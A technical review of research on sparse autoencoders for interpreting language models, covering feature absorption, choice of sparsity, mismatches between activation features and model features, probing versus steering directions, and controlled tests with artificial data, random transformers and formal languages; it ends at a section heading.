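An autoencoder with room for only one direction keeps A, which varies more than B. It then explains 99 per cent of the variance in the activation but only 0.01 per cent of the variance in what the layer reading it computes. The L1 penalty makes this worse by shrinking the strength of both directions. With a penalty weight of 1 and half the squared error as the other term, a strength of 10 on A becomes 9, while a strength of 1 on B becomes 0. A researcher who knew the reading layer's weights could rescale the two directions by their effect on that layer, so that the autoencoder kept B instead, but the activations don't contain those weights.

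Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, measured how uneven the curvature is in four language models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. They looked at the change in the model's predictions instead of its loss, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and positive otherwise. Since it is at its minimum when e = 0, the gradient term disappears and the change is about ½eᵀGe, where

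G = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J.

In the formula, J is the rate at which each output score changes as the activation moves, and p is the list of the model's next-token probabilities. Shafran and Geva moved activations along 64 random directions at 14 strengths, and the formula closely predicted how much the output changed.

They then estimated how many directions the output is sensitive to, using (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ's are the eigenvalues of G, which measure the output's sensitivity along a set of perpendicular directions. If the output were equally sensitive to m of these directions and insensitive to the rest, this number would be m. The medians for the four models ranged from 23 to 47, around 1 per cent of the residual stream's dimensions.

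An autoencoder can't drop the other 99 per cent, because the sensitive directions change with the context and one dictionary has to serve every context. The measure also gives little weight to directions with weak effects, even if there are many of them. But equal curvature is clearly a bad approximation for these models. To find out whether an autoencoder's errors tend to fall in the sensitive directions, one has to measure separately what happens when the reconstruction replaces the activation.

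*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that two reconstructions can have the same squared error and sparsity but suit different downstream layers. For example, suppose the activations are (1, 0) and (0, 1). One code reconstructs them as (1, 0) and (0, ½), and another as (½, 0) and (0, 1). Both use one latent per activation and have a total squared error of ¼. A layer that reads only the first coordinate gets the right values only from the first code, and a layer that reads only the second coordinate gets them only from the second code.

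### Features of the activations and features of the model

An autoencoder could reconstruct the activation perfectly, so that later layers lose nothing, and still divide it into the wrong parts. This is the main concern of Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025) in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. They suggest ways to distinguish more precisely between features of the activations and features of the model. Features of the activations could be the units that give the shortest description of the activations in bits. Features of the model could be those that give the simplest graph of the whole model, with a node for each feature and an edge wherever one feature helps to compute another.

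Chughtai and Bushnaq expect that any method that decomposes each layer's activations in isolation will find features of the activations. They give four examples of how these can differ from features of the model.

Data can have structure that the model ignores. Suppose a model only adds two numbers, x and y, and treats them as independent, although every pair in the data lies on a circle. An autoencoder trained on the pairs could assign a latent to each short arc of the circle. The arcs would correctly describe the data, but no computation in the model would depend on them. The post argues that text contains more relationships than a finite model can learn to use, so fully understanding the activations may be harder than understanding the model. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) makes this worry more concrete. A transformer with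 random weights has learned nothing about text, so if the metrics can't distinguish it from a trained one, a good score doesn't by itself show that a latent reflects something the model learned.

The model may also divide a curve of activations differently from the autoencoder. Suppose the activations lie on a curve in a ten-dimensional space, and an autoencoder covers it with 500 latents, each for a tiny segment. The model might represent the same curve with 100 directions, dividing most of it coarsely and a few crucial stretches very finely. Chughtai and Bushnaq say that autoencoders find latents for segments of such a curve at the input to the first layer of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, where the curve encodes a token's position in the text. If a later attention head needed exact positions only for the first 20 tokens, it would make sense to divide the start of the curve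 more finely. Minimising squared error instead favours more latents where the curve bends sharply or where there is a lot of data.

Activations can also contain by-products of approximating a function. For example, an MLP layer with ten neurons might take a number x and approximate x². The output weights read only one direction in the ten-dimensional space of neuron activations, and the nine directions perpendicular to it have no effect on the output. The same thing happens when a layer computes the absolute value of x as the sum of two neurons, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). Only one neuron is active at a time, so an autoencoder would find two latents, "x is positive" and "x is negative", with perfect reconstruction and an L0 of 1. But the next layer reads only the sum, which doesn't depend on the sign of x.

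PCA does no better in the two-neuron network. If x is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, the sum of the neurons has variance 1/12, while their difference, which no later layer reads, has variance 1/3. A commenter on the post pointed out that gradients do reveal the right direction in the x² example. The gradient of the loss with respect to the neurons is always a multiple of the output weights, so in the two-neuron network it lies along (1, 1).

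In networks this small, anyone could find the direction that matters by looking at the output weights. Chughtai and Bushnaq therefore describe a layer with 40,000 neurons that computes 80,000 functions, each using ten neurons. Each neuron takes part in 20 functions on average, and perhaps only one direction matters in each function's ten-dimensional space. Latents in the other directions would still tend to activate on text where the function is relevant, so they could look meaningful to someone reading the examples that activate them most.

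### Colour and shape

The remaining example concerns sparsity most directly. A model represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and its later layers read colour and shape separately. An autoencoder could learn a factored dictionary, with one latent for each colour and each shape, or a merged dictionary, with one latent for each kind of object. Both have four latents and can reconstruct every activation perfectly. For a red square, the factored dictionary uses two latents and the merged dictionary uses one, so the sparsity penalty favours the merged dictionary.

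The preference can reverse if several features are active at once. Suppose k colours and k shapes are active together, and each merged latent is active whenever both of its parts are. The merged dictionary then has an L0 of k², and the factored one has an L0 of 2k. With k = 1 the counts are 1 and 2, with k = 2 they tie at 4, and with k = 3 they are 9 and 6. The authors gave the k = 3 case in a reply to a comment, using nine colours and nine shapes instead of two of each. They wrote that a well-tuned autoencoder would learn the 18 factored latents instead of the 81 merged ones.

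Even this depends on when merged latents are assumed to be active. If red, blue, square and circle are all present at equal strength, "red square" plus "blue circle" reconstructs the activation with two latents, and so does "red circle" plus "blue square". In general, when all strengths are equal, k merged latents are enough, which is fewer than 2k. But the features can be paired in several equally good ways, and an encoder that computes each latent separately would have difficulty selecting one. The dictionary an autoencoder learns could therefore depend on its encoder and size as well as on k.

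Sparse coding chooses a dictionary without considering what the later layers do. Suppose there are ten colours and ten shapes. A factored dictionary has a feature for each colour and each shape, while a merged one has a feature for each combination. A later feature that responds to anything red needs one edge from the factored dictionary and ten from the merged one. A later feature that responds only to red squares needs two edges from the factored dictionary and one from the merged one. If the better dictionary is the one that gives the simpler graph, as Chughtai and Bushnaq suggest, the choice depends on which kind of later feature is more common, and the merged dictionary could be correct even when the factored one is sparser.

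### Objections and replies

Several commenters on the post thought a readable dictionary was valuable even if the model computes with different units. One argued that the model doesn't think in concepts like "red" or "red square" at all, and that the researcher's job is to translate its language into ours. In the world of four objects, the effects of "red square" and "red circle" on later layers together cover everything the model does with red. The commenter thought that knowing which concepts a model represents would already be a big achievement, even without knowing how it organises them.

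The authors replied that the same defence would work for individual neurons, since neurons describe the activations with no error and every feature of the model is a linear combination of them. They said that working out the right combinations from the later computation "is the whole job of a decomposition". The commenter answered that neurons are much harder to read than "red square", which seems a fair point. The commenter also doubted that autoencoders capture all of a model's concepts in readable form.

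This disagreement is partly about what the dictionary is for. A latent that reliably detects text about a dangerous subject may be enough for monitoring, but explaining why the model gave a particular answer requires knowing what its later layers used. Chughtai and Bushnaq argue that even monitoring can go wrong if the latents have no clean causal relationship to the model's computation.

A related objection was that different levels of description can all be legitimate. A dictionary of whole objects might be better for one analysis and a dictionary of colours and shapes for another. A researcher can use the downstream computation to move between them. This seems right, but it implies that the researcher needs information the activations don't contain.

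Other commenters thought steering could filter out unused features. Steering means adding a feature's direction to the activation while the model runs and seeing how the output changes. If the output doesn't change, the model probably doesn't use that direction. One commenter also suggested repeating the analysis on a model with random weights, since anything that still appears isn't evidence of what the model learned.

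One reply to the steering proposal was that researchers don't know what the output should look like after they change a true feature. It also isn't clear how they would tell a true feature from a direction close to it. In the earlier example with directions A and B, a step of length one along B changes the reader's output by 10, and the same step along A changes it by 0.01, so steering would rule out A. But a step of the same length in the direction halfway between them changes the output by 7.1, so the mixed direction would look like a real feature too. Steering can remove useless latents, but it is much worse at showing that the remaining ones divide the computation correctly.

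A more optimistic commenter suggested that a few sensible assumptions might be enough in most cases. If the activations split neatly into colour and shape, for example, a researcher could notice this without looking at later layers. The authors replied that a structure might be present without the model using it. They agreed that they had no conclusive argument, and said this was why the title contained "may".

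They also agreed with a commenter that transcoders and crosscoders, which use activations from more than one place in the model, have some of the same problems in their basic form. For example, an MLP might rotate a two-dimensional space without using a curve in the data, and a method that uses activations from both sides of the MLP would still find the curve.

### Detecting a feature and changing it

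One commenter who recommended steering also warned that the best direction for detecting a feature may not be the best for changing it. Someone else found this confusing and asked why, if a feature has direction v, v wouldn't also be its best detector.

Other features can overlap with v. Suppose each activation contains a truth feature t, equal to 1 or −1, along (1, 0), and an unrelated feature n along (1, 1). The activation is then (t + n, n). Its dot product with (1, 0) is t + n, which mixes the two features. Its dot product with (1, −1) is exactly t, so (1, −1) is a perfect detector. But adding (1, −1) to the activation raises t by 2 and lowers n by 1, while adding (1, 0) changes only t. If the unrelated feature were along (10, 1) instead, the perfect detector would be (1, −10), which is 84 degrees away from the truth direction.

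More generally, suppose that activations with a concept and activations without it follow Gaussian distributions with the same covariance Σ, and let Δμ be the mean with the concept minus the mean without it. The best linear detector is then Σ⁻¹Δμ. The factor Σ⁻¹ reduces the weight on directions that vary a lot for unrelated reasons. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* explains that a detector applied to brain recordings can also put weight on a source with no relevant signal to cancel noise, so the study multiplies the weights by the covariance before interpreting them.

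In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested this in three language models, using truthfulness and sentiment as the concepts. They compared the steering effects of directions ranging from a covariance-adjusted detector to Δμ, at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount. The best detectors ranked a random example with the concept above one without it 96 to 98 per cent of the time, compared with 60 to 89 per cent for Δμ. But on truthfulness, a near-optimal detector had only 21 to 64 per cent of Δμ's steering effect. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering direction was closer to Δμ than the best detector was.

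The results for sentiment were less clear. The best detectors steered about as well as Δμ, and some intermediate directions did better, although this advantage shrank or disappeared when the researchers used matching texts for detection and steering. They also calculated their detectors from a formula, so the results may not carry over exactly to trained detectors.

A direction that detects a property can differ greatly from the direction used for intervention. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) found two directions that separated fake from real inputs almost perfectly, but their cosines with the intervention direction were only 0.12 and −0.06, where 1 would mean identical directions. The two detection directions were also nearly perpendicular to each other, so very different directions can detect the same property well.

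*Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to steer with Δμ when the later layers' weights are unknown. Any linear reader that scores activations with the concept higher on average than those without it must have a positive dot product with Δμ, so moving along Δμ raises its score. Moving in any other direction would lower the score of some such reader. Δμ is therefore the safest choice when the readers are unknown, though knowing them might reveal a better direction.

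Another objection to using a detector for steering is geometric. A detector turns an activation into a number, whereas a steering vector is a change in the activation. If researchers double the size of the unit for one coordinate, the coordinate's value in the activation halves, but the detector's weight on it has to double to give the same answer. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) argues that adding a detector directly to an activation is therefore valid only if the space has ordinary Euclidean geometry. It proposes making the change in a different space, to disturb unrelated behaviour as little as possible.

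A sparse autoencoder avoids part of this problem because each latent has separate encoder and decoder directions, which in the truth example could be (1, −1) and (1, 0). But training fits both directions to the activations, and neither has to match what the later layers read. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, add that a model may have several features related to one concept, such as toxicity. No single dictionary direction would then be the right steering vector, and researchers would have to find the right combination by experiment.

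A more worrying result comes from *Finding features in transformers*, a LessWrong post that tests how far activations must be pushed along different directions before later layers respond. Directions from English to Mandarin, found by subtracting average activations (Δμ), produced a response with much smaller pushes than autoencoder directions, which behaved much like random ones. A change of language could affect almost every later token, so the comparison may overstate the general advantage of Δμ directions. The result is still evidence against assuming that a dictionary direction has a special effect on later layers because it helps to reconstruct an activation.

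Information about the later layers can also improve a detector. When Shafran and Geva restricted detectors to directions that the output is sensitive to, median steering performance improved by 17 to 118 per cent across the models, while concept detection fell by only 3 per cent. They also found that a direction can promote a concept in one context and suppress it in another, which casts some doubt on the idea that each feature of the model has one fixed direction with one fixed effect.

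### From counterexamples to trained models

The example of two models with different later layers proves that activations alone don't always determine a model's features, but it doesn't show that sparse autoencoders usually get those features wrong. In an ordinary language model, the layers are trained together, and the training signal for the early layers passes back through the later ones. The early layers therefore learn to produce activations that the later layers can use, so the statistics of the activations may contain a lot of indirect information about the later layers.

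The superposition hypothesis gives a more specific reason for optimism. Elhage and colleagues trained toy models to recover every feature separately, and this requirement shaped how the models arranged the features' directions. If later layers in a language model also need to read many sparse features separately, the directions that make the activations sparse could be the ones those layers use. The post's four examples describe ways this can fail. In one, later layers read colour and shape separately, but the two always occur together, so they are not independent, sparse features. A sparse dictionary still reconstructs the activations well in these examples, so good reconstruction can't rule out such cases.

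A mismatch is particularly likely in the residual stream, because information that only the earlier layers used stays there unless a later component removes it. An autoencoder trained on activations from the middle of the model has to reconstruct this leftover information along with whatever the remaining layers will use. The residual stream has limited space, though, so training puts some pressure on the model to use it efficiently. The argument makes a mismatch plausible but includes no estimate of how common or large mismatches are in trained models.

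## Controlled experiments in which the right answer is known

Researchers can find out how often sparse autoencoders go wrong by trying them on problems with known answers. They can build artificial activations from directions they choose, train a transformer on an invented language with fixed rules, or use a transformer with random weights, which has learned nothing for the autoencoder to find.

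### An early success

*Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022), an interim report from the AI safety company Conjecture, describes an encouraging early test. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge used random directions as the true features, with twice as many features as dimensions. Each artificial activation was a weighted sum of a few features. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. The team trained a ReLU autoencoder with an L1 penalty on these activations, then compared its dictionary with the true directions.

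They measured success by the mean max cosine similarity (MMCS), which takes each true feature's cosine similarity to the closest dictionary direction and averages over the features. A value of 1 means the dictionary contains every true feature. With a suitable penalty, the autoencoder recovered the features almost completely. This slightly surprised the team, because the loss doesn't directly reward recovery, and they had thought an autoencoder might reconstruct the data well using the wrong directions.

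The penalty could vary by almost a factor of ten without spoiling the result. The dictionary could also have up to eight times as many latents as features, though larger dictionaries needed larger penalties. When the penalty was too small, the autoencoder still reconstructed the activations well but recovered the features poorly.

Nobody can compute this similarity for a language model, because its true features are unknown. Conjecture's researchers suggested comparing separately trained dictionaries with each other instead. They reasoned that two dictionaries that agree are probably both right, because a dictionary can be wrong in many ways but right in only one. Their methods gave such different results on a small six-layer transformer than on the artificial data that the researchers called for more experiments to explain why.

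### Dictionaries that disagree

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose later compared autoencoders that differed only in their random seed, which determines the starting weights. They found that the autoencoders learned different dictionaries. By the reasoning above, at most one of these can be complete and correct.

Another, milder explanation for the disagreement is that the language model has more features than the autoencoder has latents, so two autoencoders could each find a different set of real features. Both dictionaries would then be incomplete, but not wrong about the features they contain. Bricken and colleagues observed that similar features appear in separately trained models, which is consistent with this explanation because some latents may recur while others don't.

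Agreement between seeds would not show that the dictionary is right either. All the autoencoders minimise the same loss, so if a wrong dictionary has a lower loss than the right one, they may all learn the wrong one.

### Feature absorption

Feature absorption is a mistake of this kind that can occur whenever one feature implies another. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" with a direction s and the word "short" with a perpendicular direction w. "Short" starts with S, so its activation is s + w, while the activation for another S-word is s, if we ignore everything else about that word.

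A dictionary with the two true directions needs two latents for "short". The autoencoder can use just one by changing the direction of the "short" latent from w to s + w. That latent then reconstructs the whole activation, so the "starts with S" latent can stay off. Encoder weights of s − w keep the "starts with S" latent off for "short" but still let it respond to s alone, because the dot product of s − w with s + w is 0 and with s is 1. The reconstruction is perfect for both words.

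Training can reach this solution gradually. Let δ be the share of s that the "short" latent has taken over, so that its direction is w + δs, and let the encoder weights of the general latent be s − δw. On "short", the general latent has the value 1 − δ and the specific one has the value 1. The reconstruction is

(1 − δ)s + (w + δs) = s + w,

which is exact for every δ. The L1 penalty is proportional to (1 − δ) + 1 = 2 − δ, so it falls steadily as δ rises from 0 to 1. If training fixes the length of each dictionary direction at one, the specific latent needs the value √(1 + δ²) instead of 1. The sum still falls all the way, from 2 to about 1.41.

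Partial absorption doesn't reduce an L0 penalty, because both latents remain active until δ reaches 1. Complete absorption lowers L0 from 2 to 1, and in a TopK autoencoder this allows another latent to be active. The incentive for absorption therefore isn't specific to the L1 penalty. It does depend on the hierarchy, because if w sometimes appeared without s, the absorbed direction would wrongly add s to those activations and increase the reconstruction error.

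David Chanin and colleagues found absorption in trained language models in *A is for Absorption* (2024). They used spelling as a test, which works well because anyone can check whether a word starts with S. For example, in Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, a latent in layer 3 seems to track words that start with S but is inactive on "short". They traced such gaps to more specific latents that had absorbed the first-letter direction.

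Gaps like this are easy to overlook because researchers label a latent using passages where it was active, not those where it should have been active but wasn't. Missing an S-word does no harm, but a latent for deception could have similar gaps, and a monitor based on it would fail in those cases.

Absorption also shows why the later layers matter. If a later layer reads the first letter of every word along the direction s, then "starts with S" is a feature of the model even on "short". The sparser code obscures this feature by including the first letter in a latent for a single word.

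### Too few or too many active latents

The wrong level of sparsity can corrupt a dictionary even when no feature implies another. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (*Sparse but Wrong*, 2025) tested this with artificial features whose directions were all perpendicular, so the autoencoder had no superposition to undo. Their smallest test had five features in 20 dimensions. Each feature was active 40 per cent of the time, so an average of two were active at once (a true L0 of 2). One of the five tended to occur with each of the others.

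A BatchTopK autoencoder with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions. When the researchers lowered L0 to 1.8 and started another autoencoder at the correct solution, training moved it away, and the latents for the other four features each picked up a component of the shared one. When the correlations were negative, these latents picked up a negative component instead. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect negative correlations to be especially harmful in language models, because most topics are unrelated to each other. For example, a latent for French poetry could pick up a meaningless negative component of the Harry Potter direction.

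A small calculation shows why this mixing reduces the error. Suppose features A and B have perpendicular directions and strength 1, and that A is on in half of the tokens that contain B and nowhere else. The autoencoder may use only one latent per token. If it represents B with the direction B alone, it omits A half the time, so its average squared error on these tokens is ½. If it uses B + ½A instead, its error along A is ½ on every token, and the average squared error falls to ¼. With a second latent, it could represent A separately and make no error.

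In a larger test, with 50 features in 100 dimensions and a true L0 of 11, the team trained autoencoders with an L0 of 5, 11 or 18. At 11, the autoencoder learned the true features. At 18, many latents were still correct but others mixed several features, while at 5, every latent was affected. Setting L0 too low was worse in this test than setting it too high, which most researchers already expect to cause problems.

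The team also built an autoencoder from the true directions and limited it to an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained autoencoder, whose directions were wrong. Researchers often compare autoencoders by how well they reconstruct activations at a given sparsity, which in this test would have led them to reject the correct dictionary.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a way to look for the right L0 without knowing the features. They subtract the decoder's bias from each activation, take the dot product of the result with every dictionary direction, and sort these products over a batch from largest to smallest. The score is a value well down this list. If each latent follows a single feature, most latents should be unrelated to a given activation, so the score should be close to zero. If latents mix features, many more of them will overlap with the activation,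 and the score will be higher. The researcher trains autoencoders at several L0 values and looks for the one with the lowest score. In the artificial data, the score was lowest at the true L0 of 11.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained autoencoders with 32,768 latents on the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. In the Llama model, the score had a clear minimum. In layer 5 of the Gemma model, it was nearly flat over a long range of L0 but still rose sharply when L0 was too low. In both models, this rise began when L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers that used only a few latents also performed best at about that L0, on a benchmark of over 100 text classification tasks. Many public autoencoders have an L0 below 100, so they conclude that most are too sparse.

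This is reasonable evidence against very low values, but it doesn't establish that 200 is correct. The features in the artificial data were perpendicular, whereas features in superposition overlap, so even a perfect dictionary would have some dot products away from zero. There may also be no single best value. At an L0 of 750, the distribution of scores suggested that some latents had become cleaner and others more mixed. The researchers describe the score as an imperfect guide.

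### Good reconstruction with the wrong directions

Even with the correct L0, an autoencoder may not learn the correct features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated activations from 3,200 features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions. This was a much higher ratio of features to dimensions than in the earlier tests. The features were active independently of one another, with an average of 20 active at a time. They gave each autoencoder 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20 to match the data.

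In the first experiment, all the features were equally common. A TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9 per cent of them, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders recovered almost none, although they explained about 67 per cent of the variance in the activations. With BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent.

Korznikov and colleagues then made some features far more common than others, as they seem to be in language models. All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43 per cent of the features, and the other three between 7 and 9 per cent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

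This gap is partly due to differences in how often features occur. In the experiment's distribution, the most common 9 per cent of features make up about 59 per cent of all occurrences, and the most common 43 per cent make up almost 99 per cent. An autoencoder that learned only the common features could therefore reconstruct much of each activation. The low recovery rates would matter most to someone looking for rare features, such as signs of unusual and dangerous behaviour.

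This doesn't explain the results for equally common features, where three designs reached 67 per cent but found almost none of the right directions. With thousands of latents and only 100 dimensions, many different sets of 20 latents can apparently fit an activation moderately well. These results are the clearest evidence here that a design can reconstruct activations well without finding the right features.

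The artificial data may be harder than real activations in one respect, however. It has one active feature for every five dimensions, while the team's main autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B use 160 latents in 2,304 dimensions, or one for every 14. The crowding in the artificial data causes severe interference. Even if the encoder used the true directions, more than 50 inactive features would typically have a dot product with the activation above 1, the typical strength of an active feature. A single-pass encoder would have trouble distinguishing these from the active features.

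Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data, with correlated features, would only make the task harder. That may be true of correlations, but having fewer features active at once should make it easier, and nobody knows how many are active in a real activation. TopK's success also shows that the task was possible with equally common features.

The team repeated the comparison on SynthSAEBench, a benchmark of artificial data with correlated features. TopK again did best, with an MMCS of 0.64 when 20 latents were active, while the others scored between 0.31 and 0.44. Every design improved with 100 active latents, and TopK reached 0.83. Some of the shortfall at 20 may therefore have come from having too few active latents.

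### Autoencoders with random parts

In the same paper, Korznikov and colleagues also ran tests on real activations, where they couldn't check an autoencoder against the true features. Instead, they restricted what it could learn and measured how much its scores fell. If high scores on the standard measures depend on having learned meaningful features, a version with random parts should score much worse.

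The restricted autoencoders differ in what training can change. A frozen decoder keeps its random dictionary directions throughout training, so only the encoder learns. With a frozen encoder, each latent keeps responding to the same random direction, but its threshold and dictionary direction can change. In a soft-frozen decoder, each dictionary direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

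The table gives average scores over three seeds for BatchTopK autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 160.

| Version | Variance explained | Classification with one latent | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The classification test picks the latent that best separates texts with and without some concept, such as positive sentiment, and measures its accuracy. Random guessing scores 0.5. The editing test checks whether changing latents can alter one fact without disturbing others. A successful edit might make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language.

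The team also had GPT-4o mini describe 200 latents from each version and use the descriptions to predict which passages would activate them. Average accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. With a frozen encoder, only about 30 per cent of latents scored above 0.7.

Korznikov and colleagues' claim that the restricted versions match the trained ones seems too strong. They compared the versions across three sites in two language models, with 30 statistical tests for each measure. The trained autoencoder was significantly better in all 30 tests of explained variance, 21 of the classification tests and 20 of the editing tests. With only three seeds per version, the remaining tests could easily have missed real differences.

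The editing scores are also hard to interpret. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would fail to alter the chosen fact but leave all the others intact. At two of the three sites, fully trained autoencoders scored only 0.51 to 0.53. One frozen version explained none of the variance in the activations and still scored 0.485. Similar scores at these sites mostly show that the test didn't work well for any version.

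Although the restricted versions are called "random", they can also learn a good deal. A frozen decoder leaves the encoder free to learn when each latent is active, and classification scores and descriptions depend on this. The soft-frozen directions can also move considerably. A unit vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a cosine of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to it, so a latent could move much of the way towards a true feature. By comparison, two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02.

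In a stricter test, the team required a cosine of at least 0.95, which allows a perpendicular component of at most 0.31. Explained variance fell from 0.785 to 0.691, but classification fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and editing from 0.728 to 0.681. So the scores don't depend much on how far the dictionary directions can move. This supports the team's main point that researchers can't use these scores to confirm that the directions are right.

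The frozen encoder is probably the most informative comparison for the latents' labels, because it prevents the autoencoder from learning what each latent responds to. Its classification score was 0.08 lower than the trained encoder's, and far fewer of its latents had accurate descriptions. Training therefore improves the latents, though a random latent can do surprisingly well when there are 73,728 to choose from.

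The restricted versions of TopK were also competitive, and Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's success on artificial data was therefore an artefact of the simplified setup. This doesn't follow, because if these scores can't show that an autoencoder found the right features, they also aren't evidence that TopK missed them. The team does present its results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

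### Transformers with random weights

A different control randomises the transformer instead of the autoencoder. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* compares TopK autoencoders trained on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters to autoencoders trained on randomised versions of the same models. Some versions used the weights from before training. Others had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and either kept the trained token embeddings or randomised those too.

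They also needed a control that should score badly, so they kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared.

A Llama model with 70 billion parameters generated descriptions of 100 latents from each autoencoder, then classified whether the tokens marked in a passage were the ones that activated the latent. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smaller models, the randomised versions scored worse relative to the trained ones. This fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores could distinguish trained from random one-layer transformers.

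The researchers suggest two explanations. The first is that text already has a sparse structure, which a random network preserves. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where z contains a few active features and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The directions are now the columns of WD, but the same few features are active, so an autoencoder could still find those features. A random network with several layers is not linear, but in a small example with three features in two dimensions, the structure was still visible after the data passed through a random MLP.

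The second explanation is that random networks make their inputs look sparser. To test this, the researchers compared artificial activations built from sparse features with Gaussian noise of the same mean and standard deviation. Autoencoders needed much less activity to reconstruct the sparse data than to reconstruct the noise equally well. After both had passed through a random MLP, the difference was small, and both outputs were fairly easy to describe sparsely. The researchers found a similar effect with GloVe word vectors. They don't claim to know which explanation matters more in a transformer.

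The second explanation is a bigger problem for the sparsity assumption. If a random layer can turn noise into something that looks sparse, a good sparse reconstruction is weak evidence that a model stores its features in superposition.

The latents of trained and randomised transformers did differ, however, in how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew with depth in trained models, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties, but tended to stay low in randomised ones, where latents responded to one token or a few. A latent that is active only on the word "table" is easy to describe accurately, so it can get a high score without reflecting anything the transformer has learned.

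The researchers think some latents clearly reflect learned computation, and they say they aren't claiming that sparse autoencoders fail to find learned features in trained transformers. They object to using the average score as evidence that autoencoders find such features. They also mention a chess experiment by other researchers, in which autoencoders recovered much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. They suggest that language may differ because its concepts are often tied to particular rare words, whereas a useful chess concept such as a fork need not be rare.

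### Latents that track a grammar

A latent can reflect something a transformer learned and still have no effect on the transformer's behaviour. Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, looked for such cases in small two-block transformers. They trained the transformers on languages with known grammars, including matched brackets, arithmetic expressions and simple English-like sentences. More than 99 per cent of the strings the transformers generated were valid.

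In the arithmetic language, every operator comes before the expressions it applies to. To complete a sequence correctly, the transformer must track how many more expressions the sequence needs. Menon and colleagues found a latent that was active exactly when this number was one. In the English-like language, TopK autoencoders had latents for each part of speech.

The researchers then tested whether changing these latents changed the output. They fixed the counting latent at its maximum, at zero and at minus its maximum while the transformer completed unfinished sequences. In the four examples they report, the transformer always generated the right number of expressions, whether that was one or eight. They also set the adjective latent to a range of values. Only a noun can follow an adjective in this language, so these changes should have affected which words came next. They had essentially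 no visible effect on the mix of parts of speech or on how many sentences were grammatical.

These results show that a latent can follow a variable closely without being a useful way to control it. This isn't true of every latent, since the earlier experiments by Cunningham and colleagues showed that some latents in language models do have the expected effects. The transformer must still use the count or some equivalent of it, because it couldn't complete the sequences otherwise. Several latents may carry the same information, in which case changing one would leave that information available from the others.

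Menon and colleagues also trained for such effects directly by adding a term to the loss. The term pairs each token with a similar one from the same sequence and encourages a blend of the two codes to produce the same blend of the two outputs. With this term, they found latents for adjectives, verbs and adverbs that changed the output as expected, although large changes made many sentences ungrammatical. The transformer was therefore sensitive to some directions connected with parts of speech, but the ordinary loss did not favor them.

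The extra term introduces a bias towards features whose effect on the output is close to linear. It yielded no such latents in the bracket or arithmetic languages, where the transformer has to track context.

Results also varied greatly with the training setup. On the English-like language, TopK reconstructions without normalisation left 92 per cent of the transformer's output valid on average. Normalising both the inputs and the reconstructions reduced this to 0.4 per cent. With an L1 penalty, the valid share never exceeded 1.2 per cent on this language under any normalisation scheme tested.

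### What artificial data can show

Researchers who create artificial activations choose the features, how they combine and how many are active. In all the tests above, they made each activation a sum of fixed directions, as a sparse autoencoder assumes. Success on such data shows that the method can work if a language model's activations have this form. Checking whether they do requires measurements on real models.

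Failures are more informative than successes, because they occur even though the designers gave the method much of what it needs. The experiments on L0 and on 3,200 features show that good reconstruction at a given sparsity is not enough to identify the right dictionary. They are less useful for predicting how often the method finds the wrong dictionary in a language model, because that depends on details the designers had to guess, such as how crowded the activations are and which features occur together.

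In experiments with formal languages, the designers determine less in advance, since the transformer learns its own activations. They know the grammar but not how the transformer applies it, and the transformer could follow every rule while computing with units that aren't in the grammar. Even if a latent matches a grammatical category such as adjectives, researchers still have to intervene to find out whether the transformer uses that latent.

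Artificial activations don't feed into any later layers, so tests on them can't detect the mismatch between features of the activations and features of the model. In the earlier example of coloured squares and circles, one designer could add a colour direction to a shape direction, while another could give each object a single direction equal to the same sum. The activations would be identical, but if an autoencoder learned a latent for each object, the first designer would count these latents as wrong and the second would count them as right.

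## Whether language-model activations have the assumed structure

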